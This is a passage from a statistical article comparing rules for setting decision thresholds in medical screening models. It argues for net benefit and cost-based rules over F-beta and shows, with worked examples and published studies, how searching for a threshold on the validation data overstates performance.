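Van Calster and colleagues ran a similar test on ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, which underestimated the risk of the 894 women in their data. They corrected its probabilities with a logistic regression and recalculated the measures, using a threshold of 0.10 wherever a measure needs one:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
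| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 | Better |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −370 | −337 | Better |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 | Slightly better |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 37.4 | 43.3 | Better |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 | Worse |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.597 | 0.399 | Worse |
| Correlation between flags and diagnoses | 0.625 | 0.480 | Worse |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 | Worse |

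Every strictly proper measure improved, while every improper summary of the classifications except the diagnostic odds ratio got worse. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of disease among flagged patients divided by the odds among unflagged patients.

The correction raised most of the scores and moved 118 more women above the threshold, 13 with cancer and 105 without. This adds about 8 unnecessary advanced operations per extra cancer detected, just under the limit of 9 that a 10% threshold implies, so the change was a small gain. But F1 fell, and F2 fell from 0.895 to 0.878.

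Part of the improvement in the strictly proper measures arises because the researchers fitted and evaluated the correction on the same women. Their simulation is stronger evidence because they generated the data and so knew the true probabilities. Across 2,000 simulated datasets with a prevalence of about 30%, at a threshold of 0.10, the correct model had an average F1 of 0.500 and a net benefit of 0.231. A model that doubled everyone's log-odds, which makes the probabilities too extreme, had a higher F1 (0.562) but a lower net benefit (0.204).

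They allow one exception for F1, when the decision threshold equals the prevalence. This exception doesn't hold in general, because the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. In their simulation that threshold was about 0.28, which happened to be close to the prevalence of 0.30. In the worked example the best threshold for F1 is 0.259, but the prevalence is 0.01.

All of this applies to a clinic that fixes its threshold first and then uses F1 to judge the model. A developer who instead searches every threshold for the highest F-beta gets the same result from the correct model and the faulty one. Halving the scores doesn't change their order, so the search flags the same 150 people and F2 is 0.582 for both models. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the highest value over all thresholds can be proper, though not strictly proper. For choosing a threshold, the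 serious objection is therefore that F-beta mixes statistical quality with a ratio of harms that nobody has stated and that changes with the quality of the model.

### What its defenders can say

Precision and recall are both worth reporting because they show a clinic what share of its call-backs are worthwhile and what share of cases it catches. That is a weaker reason to combine them, because very different programmes can have the same score. An F2 of 0.58 can mean a precision of 0.43 with a recall of 0.64, or a precision of 1 with a recall of 0.53.

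F-beta also spares the developer from stating how harmful each kind of error is. Assel and Vickers reply that a doctor who cannot compare the harm of a biopsy with the harm of a delayed diagnosis cannot use a risk estimate either. This goes a bit too far, since a programme can agree on a maximum call-back rate without quantifying the harm of a missed cancer. But clinicians and payers can at least argue about a call-back limit, while hardly anyone outside machine learning has an opinion on beta.

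The third defence is that F-beta suits rare classes. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) lists fields where leaving out true negatives makes sense, such as document search, fraud detection and matching records between databases. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about lesion detection, where a program marks suspicious spots on an image and nobody can count the healthy spots it leaves unmarked. That argument doesn't apply to classifying patients, because a screening programme can count the healthy people it doesn't flag.

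Textbook-style advice still favours F-beta in medicine. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends recall-weighted measures and threshold tuning for diagnosis, after tests that included a standard breast tumour dataset. On that dataset, the average F1 was 0.9526 and the average F2 was 0.9498. The paper presents F2 as a clearer reflection of missed cancers, but a clinic would learn more from the number of missed cancers than from a gap of 0.003.

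The best theoretical defence of F-beta comes from *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025), which studies its use for ranking competing classifiers. Rankings by any F-beta satisfy a set of axioms for sensible rankings, while rankings by the plain average of precision and recall do not. As beta rises, the ranking moves from the precision ranking to the recall ranking with the fewest possible swaps.

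F1 is rarely the midpoint between the precision and recall rankings, however. For each pair of classifiers that precision and recall rank in opposite orders, one value of beta produces a tie, and the midpoint is calculated from the median of the squares of these values. On the leaderboard of a medical imaging contest with 16 entries, the midpoint was a beta of 0.43. Any beta above about 1.5 reproduced the recall ranking exactly, so ranking the entries by F2 would have been the same as ranking them by recall alone. These results support using F-beta to order a leaderboard, but the midpoint depends on which classifiers enter and doesn't account for what happens to patients after they are flagged.

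Could a better choice of beta rescue the score? Assel and Vickers tested this with four imaginary tests for an aggressive cancer that affects 20% of the patients. Their doctors would do up to 10 biopsies to find one more cancer. Here are the results for 10,000 patients, with net benefit at a threshold of 0.10:

| Test (sensitivity / specificity) | Biopsies | Cancers found | F1 | F2 | Net benefit |
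|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 90% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1,111 |
| 90% / 60% | 5,000 | 1,800 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1,444 |
| 95% / 50% | 5,900 | 1,900 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1,456 |
| 99% / 47% | 6,220 | 1,980 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1,509 |

Each step down the table requires fewer than 10 biopsies per extra cancer found (5, 9 and 4), so each test is better than the one above it. F1 is highest for the first test, which is no better than a biopsy for everyone. F2 is highest for the best test but ranks the middle two in the wrong order. F3 ranks all four correctly here, but not when the prevalence is 12.5%.

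Assel and Vickers built their example to make F-beta fail. It is enough to refute a general claim about the score, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Vickers is an author of both critiques and also co-wrote the 2006 paper that introduced decision curve analysis, the main alternative to F-beta, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Complaints about the score also predate theirs. In *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), Powers, who works on computing and language, called it unsuitable for most purposes.

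### Net benefit at a threshold fixed beforehand

Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives, each weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of finding a case:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people screened and t is the decision threshold. At t = 0.0625 the weight is 1/15. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, ask clinicians and patients how many false alarms they would accept to find one more case, and convert the answer into t.
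2. Check on local patients that the scores are calibrated, and recalibrate them if they are not.
3. Flag everyone who scores t or more, and calculate net benefit.
4. Compare it with flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and with flagging everyone.
5. Repeat for every threshold that a reasonable clinician might choose, and plot the results. This plot is a decision curve.

Here the first step sets the threshold, and net benefit then shows whether the model is worth using at that threshold and which of several models is best. In the worked example, flagging scores of 0.10 and above finds 79 cases with 221 false alarms. The net benefit is 79 − 221/15 = 64.3 per 10,000 people, equivalent to finding 64.3 cases with no false alarms. Flagging everyone gives a net benefit of −560.

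ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple strategies at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.40, the range that clinicians considered reasonable, so surgeons who disagree about the threshold can still agree to use the model. *Clinical variables provide the main predictive signal for early in-hospital rehabilitation triage* reports a stroke model's net benefit at prespecified thresholds of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, because hospitals differ in how many unnecessary referrals they tolerate. Cabitza and Jurman (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, call for routine use of clinically meaningful thresholds and analyses of this kind.

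The method assumes that the scores are calibrated near t, that every detected case brings the same benefit, and that people act on the flag. If calibration is poor, a model that ranks people well can have a lower net benefit than flagging nobody. Net benefit also doesn't measure whether probabilities away from t are accurate. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, a model that pushed every risk towards 0 or 1 without crossing the threshold had the same net benefit as the correct model, which is one reason they recommend a calibration plot alongside net benefit.

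### Minimum expected cost

Another procedure starts from the same ratio but finds the threshold from data. The developer assigns a cost to each missed case and each false alarm, tries every threshold on the validation set, and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends expected cost over F-beta for any system that makes yes-or-no decisions.

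With a cost of 15 per missed case and 1 per false positive, flagging scores of 0.10 and up in the worked example gives a total cost of 15 × 21 + 221 = 536, compared with 626 from 0.25 up and 576 from 0.05 up. Unlike using a fixed threshold of 0.0625, searching for the threshold with the lowest total cost doesn't require calibrated scores. If the faulty model halves the scores, the search returns 0.05 and flags the same 300 people.

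Choosing the threshold with the lowest observed cost requires enough data. With costs of 9 for a false negative and 1 for a false positive, the lowest-cost threshold for ADNEX was 0.06 before recalibration and 0.15 afterwards, and the cost per woman was 0.355 in both cases. The right threshold for calibrated scores is 0.10, where the cost was 0.371. Some of the advantage of 0.15 is probably due to chance in a sample of 894.

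A model can also be judged by its expected regret, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) defines as the extra cost of using the model instead of the best possible decision rule. The paper also reviewed work from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health, and found that accuracy and AUROC dominated while proper scores such as the Brier score were rare.

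Decision curves have a counterpart in computer science, the cost curve, and Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, worked out how the two relate. In one type, the Brier curve, the threshold equals the share of the total cost that belongs to a false alarm, just as in decision curve analysis. The loss at each threshold is then

loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN / N + t × FP / N]

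and net benefit = prevalence − loss / (2 × (1 − t)). At any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit therefore always has the lowest loss. In the worked example the loss is 67.0 per 10,000 from 0.10 up, 72.0 from 0.05 up and 78.3 from 0.25 up, the same order as before.

Net benefit and the Brier curve can disagree when you add up results over several thresholds. As the threshold changes, net benefit holds the value of a found case constant and changes the harm of a false alarm, while the Brier curve holds the sum of the two constant. Millard and colleagues show that neither assumption fits every decision. For example, doctors use a higher risk threshold for statins plus lifestyle advice than for the advice alone, because the combination costs more and has more side effects, but it also prevents more disease. Millard and colleagues recommend working out how much each kind of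 error matters in the particular decision before comparing models across thresholds. They also suggest plotting the net benefit a model would have with perfect calibration, so that a hospital can see how much it would gain from recalibrating the model instead of replacing it.

### Youden's index and sensitivity floors

Youden's index is sensitivity + specificity − 1. For chest X-rays, Wienholt and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes it. This rule doesn't require anyone to state how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, but it sets the risk threshold at the prevalence. In the worked example, the index is 0.848 whether 500 or 1,000 people are flagged, because the additional 500 people have a risk of 1%, equal to the prevalence.

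A sensitivity floor is easier to explain to a committee. The programme decides that it must find at least, say, 90% of cases, and takes the highest threshold that does so, which keeps false alarms as low as possible. As with the sepsis alerts, the drawback is that nobody chooses how many false alarms an extra case may cost:

| Required sensitivity | Lowest score flagged | People flagged | False alarms per case in the last group added |
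|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 150 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 300 | 9 |
| 85% | 0.05 | 500 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 99 |

Raising the sensitivity floor from 85% to 90% doubles the number of people flagged and finds 5 more cases. A floor still makes sense when a contract or regulator imposes one, or when clinicians cannot agree on how to weigh missed cases against false positives, but the committee should see a table like this one before it sets the floor.

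### Matching human readers

Some evaluators choose the threshold at which the program makes as many errors of one kind as radiologists do. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared a commercial program from the company Lunit, which funded the work, with 1,258 readers from the English screening programme. The test set held 1,200 breasts, 318 of them with cancer. The program scores each breast from 0 to 100, and the researchers tried three cut-offs:

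| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average human reader | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| AI at 10 or more (developer's cut-off) | 88.7% | 87.4% |
| AI at 4.5 or more (matches human specificity) | 92.1% | 79.2% |
| AI at 10.5 or more (matches human sensitivity) | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Matching the average reader's false alarm rate allows a fair comparison. At that rate, the program found 293 of the 318 cancers and the reader found 278, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Using the same match to set a working threshold assumes that the readers' own trade-off is right and that they behave on the test as they do in the clinic. Neither assumption is safe here, because the organisers chose difficult images, more than a quarter of the breasts had cancer, and the readers' specificity of 79.2% is far below the 98.5% that radiologists reached in the Swedish screening trial.

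The trade-off also looks different at screening prevalence. Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 4.5 found 11 more cancers and caused about 73 more false alarms, or about 7 per extra cancer. If the same rates held in a population where 1% had cancer, there would be roughly 240 false alarms per extra cancer. The rates would not hold exactly, because ordinary images are easier to classify, so a cut-off of 4.5 from this test set is weak evidence for where a clinic should set its own.

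### A mammography rule that borrows the name

Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, set thresholds for three AI services on 663,606 mammograms from Moscow, of which radiologists had rated 2.9% suspicious. They plot one curve of true positives minus weighted true negatives and another of false positives minus weighted false negatives, and set the threshold where the curves cross. Despite the title, this is not net benefit in the usual sense. Subtracting true negatives counts each correctly reassured woman as a loss.

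Compared with Youden's index, the rule raised average sensitivity from 64% to 87% and cut average specificity from 80% to 49%. Specificity landed between 48% and 51% for all seven versions of the software, so in practice the rule flagged about half of the healthy women whatever the program. (The abstract reports a threefold reduction in false positives, but the results show an increase.)

The standard net benefit formula gives a different result. Using these averages, the rule finds about 67 more suspicious cases per 10,000 women but adds about 3,000 false alarms, or 45 for each extra case. For a clinic that accepts 19 false alarms per extra case, net benefit falls from about 85 per 10,000 women to slightly below zero, which is worse than switching the software off.

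Pamova and colleagues list the costs needed for a proper calculation. A false alarm costs at most 4,886 rubles to resolve, and treatment costs 305,131 rubles at stage 1 and 553,038 at stage 3. If every extra case moved from stage 3 to stage 1, the saving would pay for 51 false alarms. A move from stage 2 to stage 1 would pay for only 25. On money alone, 45 false alarms per case is therefore defensible only if doctors would otherwise have found nearly every extra cancer at a late stage. These figures leave out the value of a life saved, which would justify more false alarms, and the anxiety of half the healthy women screened, which would justify fewer.

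### When nobody is sure of the right ratio

Each of the cost-based rules needs a ratio, and clinicians disagree widely about what it should be. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, approach this kind of uncertainty by trying to keep the maximum regret small. Regret is the welfare a decision-maker loses compared with someone who knows the true risks. They are mainly concerned with the use of a prediction model of the wrong form together with one conventional threshold for everybody, such as the predicted five-year risk of 1.66% that American guidance has used for preventive breast cancer drugs.

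Maximum regret is zero with a correct model, unlimited data and the right threshold. If the model is wrong, the theoretically right threshold can do badly, and a different one may do better. Dominitz and Manski found large losses when they allowed any pattern of risk. When they assumed that risk never falls as the predictor rises, well-chosen thresholds often brought the losses close to zero. They say much of the analysis also applies, with small changes, when the benefits and harms are uncertain too.

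The idea is easy to try on the worked example. Suppose a clinic knows only that it should accept between 4 and 19 false alarms per case. For each number of people flagged, this is the largest possible loss per 10,000 people, measured in two ways:

| People flagged | Largest loss in cases found (benefit of a case fixed) | Largest loss in false alarms (harm of a false alarm fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24.7 | 470 |
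| 150 | 7.9 | 150 |
| 300 | 18.8 | 75 |
| 500 | 56.3 | 225 |

If the clinic knows how much finding a case helps but is unsure how much harm a false alarm does, flagging 150 people, the F2 choice, is safest. If it knows the harm of a false alarm but is unsure how much early treatment helps, flagging 300 is safest. Millard and colleagues describe this problem, which arises because comparing losses across thresholds requires deciding which of the two quantities to hold fixed. In screening, the harm of a follow-up test is usually better known than the benefit of finding a cancer early, which favours the second column.

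### The rules side by side

Here is what each rule does in the worked example, for a clinic that accepts 15 false alarms per case:

| Rule | Lowest score flagged | People flagged | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.50 | 70 | 44 | 26 | 42.3 |
| Highest F2 | 0.25 | 150 | 64 | 86 | 58.3 |
| Specificity of at least 98.5%, as for human readers | 0.25 | 150 | 64 | 86 | 58.3 |
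| Threshold fixed at 0.0625, or lowest expected cost | 0.10 | 300 | 79 | 221 | 64.3 |
| Sensitivity of at least 85% | 0.05 | 500 | 89 | 411 | 61.6 |
| Youden's index | 0.05 or 0.01 | 500 or 1,000 | 89 or 94 | 411 or 906 | 61.6 or 33.6 |
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 94 | 906 | 33.6 |

The cost-based rules rank first because the last column uses the clinic's own ratio. A clinic with a different ratio would get a different ranking, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative than the order. Compared with the right threshold, F2 loses the equivalent of 6 cases per 10,000 people screened, F1 loses 22, and a 90% sensitivity floor loses 31.

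F-beta and net benefit lead to the same decisions when the best F-beta divided by 1 + b² is close to the clinic's threshold. In this example, the F2 threshold flags the right people for any clinic that accepts between 3 and 9 false alarms per case, and the F1 threshold does so for any that accepts between 1 and 3. F3 would suit the clinic in the table almost perfectly. Its best value is 0.658, which gives a threshold of 0.066, equivalent to accepting about 14 false alarms per case. If the developers improved the model, the best F3 would rise and the threshold would rise with it, so F3 would no longer match the clinic as well.

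The two measures also agree whenever one option finds more cases with fewer false alarms than another. In the mammography comparison by Taib and colleagues, the program at its developer's cut-off beat the average reader on both counts, so its F1, F2 and net benefit are all higher, whatever ratio the clinic uses.

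## Why a threshold looks better on the data that chose it

The comparison of threshold rules assumed that the validation counts matched the true risks. In the worked example, exactly half of the 40 people who scored 0.50 had the disease, as did exactly a quarter of the 80 who scored 0.25. A real validation set is only a sample, so by chance some groups contain a few more cases than their risk implies and others a few fewer. Choosing the threshold that did best on that sample favours thresholds whose results were improved by chance.

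A threshold chosen on a sample of patients may not be the best one for the population, and it usually performs better on that sample than it will on new patients.

The search can often choose a different threshold and still overstate F1 only slightly. In the worked example, flagging the top 70 people gives almost the same F1 as flagging the top 150. If a developer drew many new validation sets of 10,000 people from the same population, the search would choose the top 150 in about 45% of them, by a rough calculation. Yet it would overstate F1 by only about 0.015 on average, because the two options are nearly equally good. With validation sets of 1,000 people and 10 cases, the random variation and the overstatement would both be about three times as large, which would bring the overstatement to roughly 0.05.

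### Cases matter more than patients

A classifier that finds 18 of 20 cases has a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%. Adding healthy people to the study does not narrow that interval, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, a developer has to screen about 2,000 people to get 20 cases. The 1,980 healthy people would be enough to estimate a specificity of 98.2% to within about 0.6 percentage points.

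Finding 180 of 200 cases narrows the interval for recall to about 85% to 94%, but the developer would have to screen 20,000 people to get 200 cases. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. F-beta is also imprecise when there are few cases, since precision and recall both depend on the number of cases found.

### Resampling a depression questionnaire

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured both errors with real patients. The questionnaire (PHQ-9) has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27. The researchers pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. In that population, a cut-off of 8 or more gave the highest sum of sensitivity (80.4%) and specificity (82.0%).

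They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 people) from the pool. In each sample they picked the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity and recorded its accuracy on the same people, as a typical published study would.

In samples of 100 participants, the cut-off that looked best ranged from 2 to 21. It was the correct value, 8, in only 17% of samples, and 7, 8 or 9 in 45%. In samples of 1,000 participants, it still ranged from 5 to 11, and was 8 in 33% of samples and between 7 and 9 in 79%. All the samples came from the same population, so the variation was due to chance alone.

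The table compares the average accuracy in the samples with the population's accuracy at a cut-off of 8. The differences are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the samples understated accuracy:

| Participants | Cases (average) | Sensitivity, best cut-off in sample | Specificity, best cut-off in sample | Sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
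| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | 50 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Some of the extra sensitivity could be real, because a lower cut-off does catch more depressed people. But no cut-off has a higher sum of sensitivity and specificity in the population than 8 does. The samples overstated that sum by 7.0 points with 100 participants and 1.2 with 1,000, entirely by chance.

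The bias came from searching for the best cut-off, not from the small samples themselves. When the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 beforehand, results from individual samples still varied widely, but their average was within a point of the true value at every sample size (last column).

Published studies are often as small as these samples. The median study in the pool had 194 participants and 28 cases, and the studies' own best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues also cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% found a best cut-off other than the standard one. The authors of 40% of those studies recommended their own cut-off for their population. Researchers often conclude that different groups of patients need different cut-offs, but these results suggest that many of the differences are chance. (The population's cut-off of 8 is not advice for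 clinics either, because the pool mixes studies that diagnosed depression in different ways. The standard cut-off is 10.)

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a similar pattern with a questionnaire for depression around childbirth. The best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100, which overstated sensitivity by 7 points, and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000, which overstated it by 1 point.

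### From questionnaires to classifiers

A threshold search uses only the scores and the diagnoses, so it works the same way whether a score comes from nine questions or millions of image pixels. In both cases, a threshold can look good by chance in a particular group of patients. The risk can be greater with a neural network, which may give every patient a different score and so offer more thresholds to try than a questionnaire with 28 possible scores.

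The size of the error depends on the number of cases, the measure and how flat the measure's curve is near its peak. Screening for rare diseases is especially prone to this error because samples contain few cases. A sample of 1,000 people contains about 100 cases at the 10% prevalence in the depression data, but only about 10 at 1% prevalence.

*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) repeated the search on resampled data for forecasts of rare events. The threshold with the highest F1 varied by more than 0.55 across levels of rarity, and varied considerably within each level. The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy stayed between 0.02 and 0.19. Balanced accuracy was more stable, but a stable rule can still give the wrong relative weight to false positives and false negatives.

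Some developers of medical AI still choose and test thresholds on the same patients. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) tested a chest X-ray model on 1,047 images from an Indian hospital network, looking for five serious findings such as a collapsed lung or a misplaced tube. Each finding was present in about 27 to 54 images (2.6% to 5.2%). They chose a threshold for each finding on these images and reported the model's accuracy on the same images.

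They disclosed this and used three-fold cross-validation to estimate how much it inflates the results, choosing each threshold on two thirds of the images and testing it on the rest. In the depression samples with 20 to 50 cases, the threshold search overstated sensitivity by 2.2 to 4.9 percentage points. An error of that size here would be about one patient among 27. The cross-validation estimate is also imprecise, because each third of the images has only about nine cases of the rarest finding.

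### The winner's curse

F1 is particularly prone to the winner's curse, in which a few patients who rank at the top by luck determine the threshold. Lipton and colleagues calculated how large a validation set must be to prevent a single such patient from doing so. They assumed a model whose scores are pure noise, so flagging everyone is best and gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, this F1 is 0.0198.

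Suppose that in a validation set of n people, the person with the highest score happens to have the disease. A threshold that flags only that person has a precision of 1 and an F1 of about 2 / (2 + bn). With 1,000 people this is 0.17, more than eight times the F1 from flagging everyone. The lucky threshold wins whenever

2 / (2 + bn) > 2b / (1 + b)

which rearranges to

n < (1 − b) / b²

At a prevalence of 1%, one lucky patient can determine which threshold is chosen if the validation set has fewer than about 9,900 people. The limit is 90 people at a prevalence of 10% and 999,000 at 0.1%.

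The top-ranked person has the disease with probability only b, which is 1% here. But other thresholds can also beat flagging everyone by chance, so the problem continues above 9,900 people. With 10,000 people, two cases among the 100 highest scorers give an F1 of 4 / 200 = 0.0200, just above the 0.0198 from flagging everyone. The chance of at least two such cases is about 26%. Lipton and colleagues simulated the search 10,000 times at each of several prevalences, with a million people each time. As the prevalence fell, the chosen thresholds went from flagging almost everyone to flagging almost nobody.

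This problem is smaller when the threshold is chosen to maximize accuracy rather than F1. The chance of picking the wrong threshold for accuracy shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, and the errors that remain tend to be small. A search for the highest F1 can pick a threshold at the opposite end of the scale from the right one.

Chance inflates a good model's results less, because its highest scorers include many real cases and one lucky case matters less among them. But a program that looks for dozens of conditions may be close to guessing on the rarest, as with three heart diagnoses in *CODE-II* for which the model found no cases in the test set at the chosen thresholds.

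### One rule at seven hospitals

Keeping the test patients out of the search prevents it from inflating the reported performance, but does not guarantee that the threshold will work elsewhere. For *Cyst-X*, Pan, Durak and colleagues (2025) assembled MRI scans of 764 patients from seven centres in the United States, Turkey and the Netherlands. Their main task was to separate high-risk from low-risk cysts of a type that can turn into pancreatic cancer, with a target specificity of at least 90%.

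For each trained model, the researchers took the lowest threshold that reached 90% specificity on the validation set and fixed it before testing. With T2-weighted MRI, a common type of scan, average specificity on test patients from the same centres was 86%, and sensitivity was 45%. The validation sets had only about 55 low-risk patients each, so classifying one patient differently changed specificity by nearly 2 percentage points. The researchers had also used these sets to decide when to stop training, which may have made the models look better on them.

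The researchers then trained the model on six centres, chose the threshold with validation patients from those six, and tested it at the seventh. They repeated this for each centre:

| Centre left out | High-risk cysts flagged | Sensitivity | Low-risk cysts not flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 10 of 24 | 42% | 77 of 79 | 97% |
| Mayo Clinic Florida | 46 of 63 | 73% | 28 of 42 | 67% |
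| Northwestern University | 1 of 16 | 6% | 119 of 127 | 94% |
| Allegheny Health Network | 4 of 4 | 100% | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| Mayo Clinic Arizona | 4 of 16 | 25% | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Istanbul University | 5 of 14 | 36% | 42 of 46 | 91% |
| Erasmus Medical Center | 2 of 15 | 13% | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| All centres | 72 of 152 | 47% | 303 of 344 | 88% |

The rule nearly met its target overall, at 88%, but only three of the seven centres were above 90%. At Northwestern, the program missed 15 of 16 high-risk cysts but was still 84% accurate because most cysts there were low-risk.

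Chance could explain some of the spread. The interval for 5 of 7 patients in Arizona runs from about 29% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use. But the interval for Mayo Clinic Florida, roughly 50% to 80%, is well below the target, so the program's scores probably behave differently there.

Choosing the threshold on validation data was still useful. Across the five models that the researchers tested on patients from the same centres, the standard deviation of sensitivity was 31 points at the default threshold of 0.5 and 10 points at the chosen thresholds. Each training run put its scores on a somewhat different scale, and choosing a separate threshold for each model partly corrected for that.

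Pan and colleagues also disclose that they picked the 90% target after seeing that three radiologists had specificities of 90%, 97% and 95% on the same patients. The test data therefore influenced the target, although they did not determine the thresholds themselves. For this reason, the researchers describe their comparison with the radiologists as exploratory.

### Planning and splitting the data

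The safest remedy is to collect enough cases. To estimate a sensitivity S to within a margin d, a study needs about

1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is about 140 cases, or 14,000 people at a prevalence of 1%. Deliberately adding known cases is cheaper, but it raises the prevalence and so changes precision and F-beta.

The sensitivity in the formula is a guess and may be badly wrong. In *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), a collection of conference abstracts, Zapf and Hoyer cite a study in which the expected sensitivity was 91% and the observed sensitivity was 75.8%. For a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 126 cases at 91% but 282 at 75.8%. Zapf and Hoyer propose recalculating the sample size partway through the study from the results so far, and show that this can be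 done without raising the risk of a false positive conclusion. However, this makes the study more complicated, and its budget can't be known at the start.

Developers should separate validation patients from test patients before anyone looks at the results. Each person should be in only one group, even if they have several scans. This removes the bias from the reported performance but leaves fewer cases for each task. If a developer has 100 cases and puts half in each group, the threshold is based on 50 cases instead of 100. The test result is also less certain, since finding 45 of 50 cases gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 78% to 97%. Some studies, including a Swiss one on mammography, have too few cancers to split at all.

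### When there are too few cases to split

Nested cross-validation lets every patient contribute both to choosing thresholds and to testing them, but never both at once:

1. Divide the patients into five parts with the same share of cases.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, train the model and choose a threshold with an ordinary cross-validated search.
3. Apply that model and threshold to the part set aside, and count the true positives, false positives and false negatives.
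4. Repeat for each of the other parts, add up the counts and calculate F-beta.

The main drawback is computing time. With five-fold cross-validation inside each round, the developer trains the model 30 times, which is trivial for a logistic regression but can be impractical for a large image model. The result also describes the whole procedure, not one particular threshold, so the developer still has to run the search once more on all the data to get the threshold for the clinic. If the model is already trained and none of these patients were in its training data, only the threshold search needs repeating, which takes almost no computing time. Ranjit and colleagues did this.

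Bootstrapping shows how uncertain the threshold itself is:

1. From the n validation patients, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Search for the best threshold in this new sample, and record the threshold and its F-beta.
3. Apply the same threshold to the original validation set, and record F-beta there.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.

The middle 95% of the recorded thresholds gives an approximate interval. The average gap between the F-beta scores in steps 2 and 3 estimates how much the search overstates performance, and the developer can subtract it from the original result. Levis and colleagues recommend considering both the interval and the correction, although they say that mental health researchers still need to test such methods.

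In the worked example, the F1 search would choose a threshold of 0.25 nearly as often as 0.50. The developer could not choose between them from the data, so the choice should depend on the harm of a false alarm.

Bootstrapping a finished model's scores takes seconds, but it is unreliable with only a few cases. It also cannot make up for types of patients who are missing from the data.

### Steadier ways to choose

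Smoothing reduces the influence of individual patients. Instead of counting cases at every threshold, the developer fits one smooth curve to the scores of people with the disease and another to the scores of healthy people. These curves give recall R and specificity S at any threshold, and for a prevalence π,

F-beta = (1 + b²) × π × R / (b² × π + π × R + (1 − π) × (1 − S))

where b is now beta. The developer then takes the highest point of this smooth curve.

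Fitting a smooth curve to the scores requires an assumption about their shape. Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, points out that researchers comparing rules for choosing cut-offs have neglected the choice of curve, although it affects the result. Raw counts require no such assumption but give a jagged curve. A bell-shaped curve is smooth, but it can put the threshold in the wrong place if the real scores are skewed. For a rare disease, the threshold often depends on the few healthy people with high scores, where there is the least data for fitting a smooth curve.

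Ghosal also argues for letting the cut-off vary with characteristics such as sex, because some markers of Alzheimer's disease differ between men and women. This is compatible with Levis and colleagues' warning that many apparent differences between groups are due to chance, if researchers model the effect of sex on all the scores together, as Ghosal does, instead of searching for a separate cut-off in each small group. Even then, the data have to support a real difference before the cut-off is allowed to vary.

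Calibrating the scores and then calculating the threshold relies even less on a search. A common method, logistic recalibration, estimates only two numbers, a shift and a stretch, from all the validation patients, so one lucky patient usually has little influence. The threshold is then harm / (harm + benefit), or the best F-beta divided by 1 + b². In the worked example, overstating F1 by 0.015 would move the calculated threshold by less than 0.01, whereas the threshold chosen by search could jump between 0.25 and 0.50.

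Calibration needs cases too, and it may not carry over to new hospitals. In *Cyst-X*, the raw scores were far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.19 on T2-weighted scans, where 1 is ideal. Recalibrating each model on its validation patients raised the slope to 0.74. On patients from the same centres, the recalibrated models had a higher net benefit than flagging everyone or flagging nobody at thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40. At centres the models had not seen, they had this advantage for both kinds of MRI scan only at 0.30.

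### Fixing the threshold and reporting it

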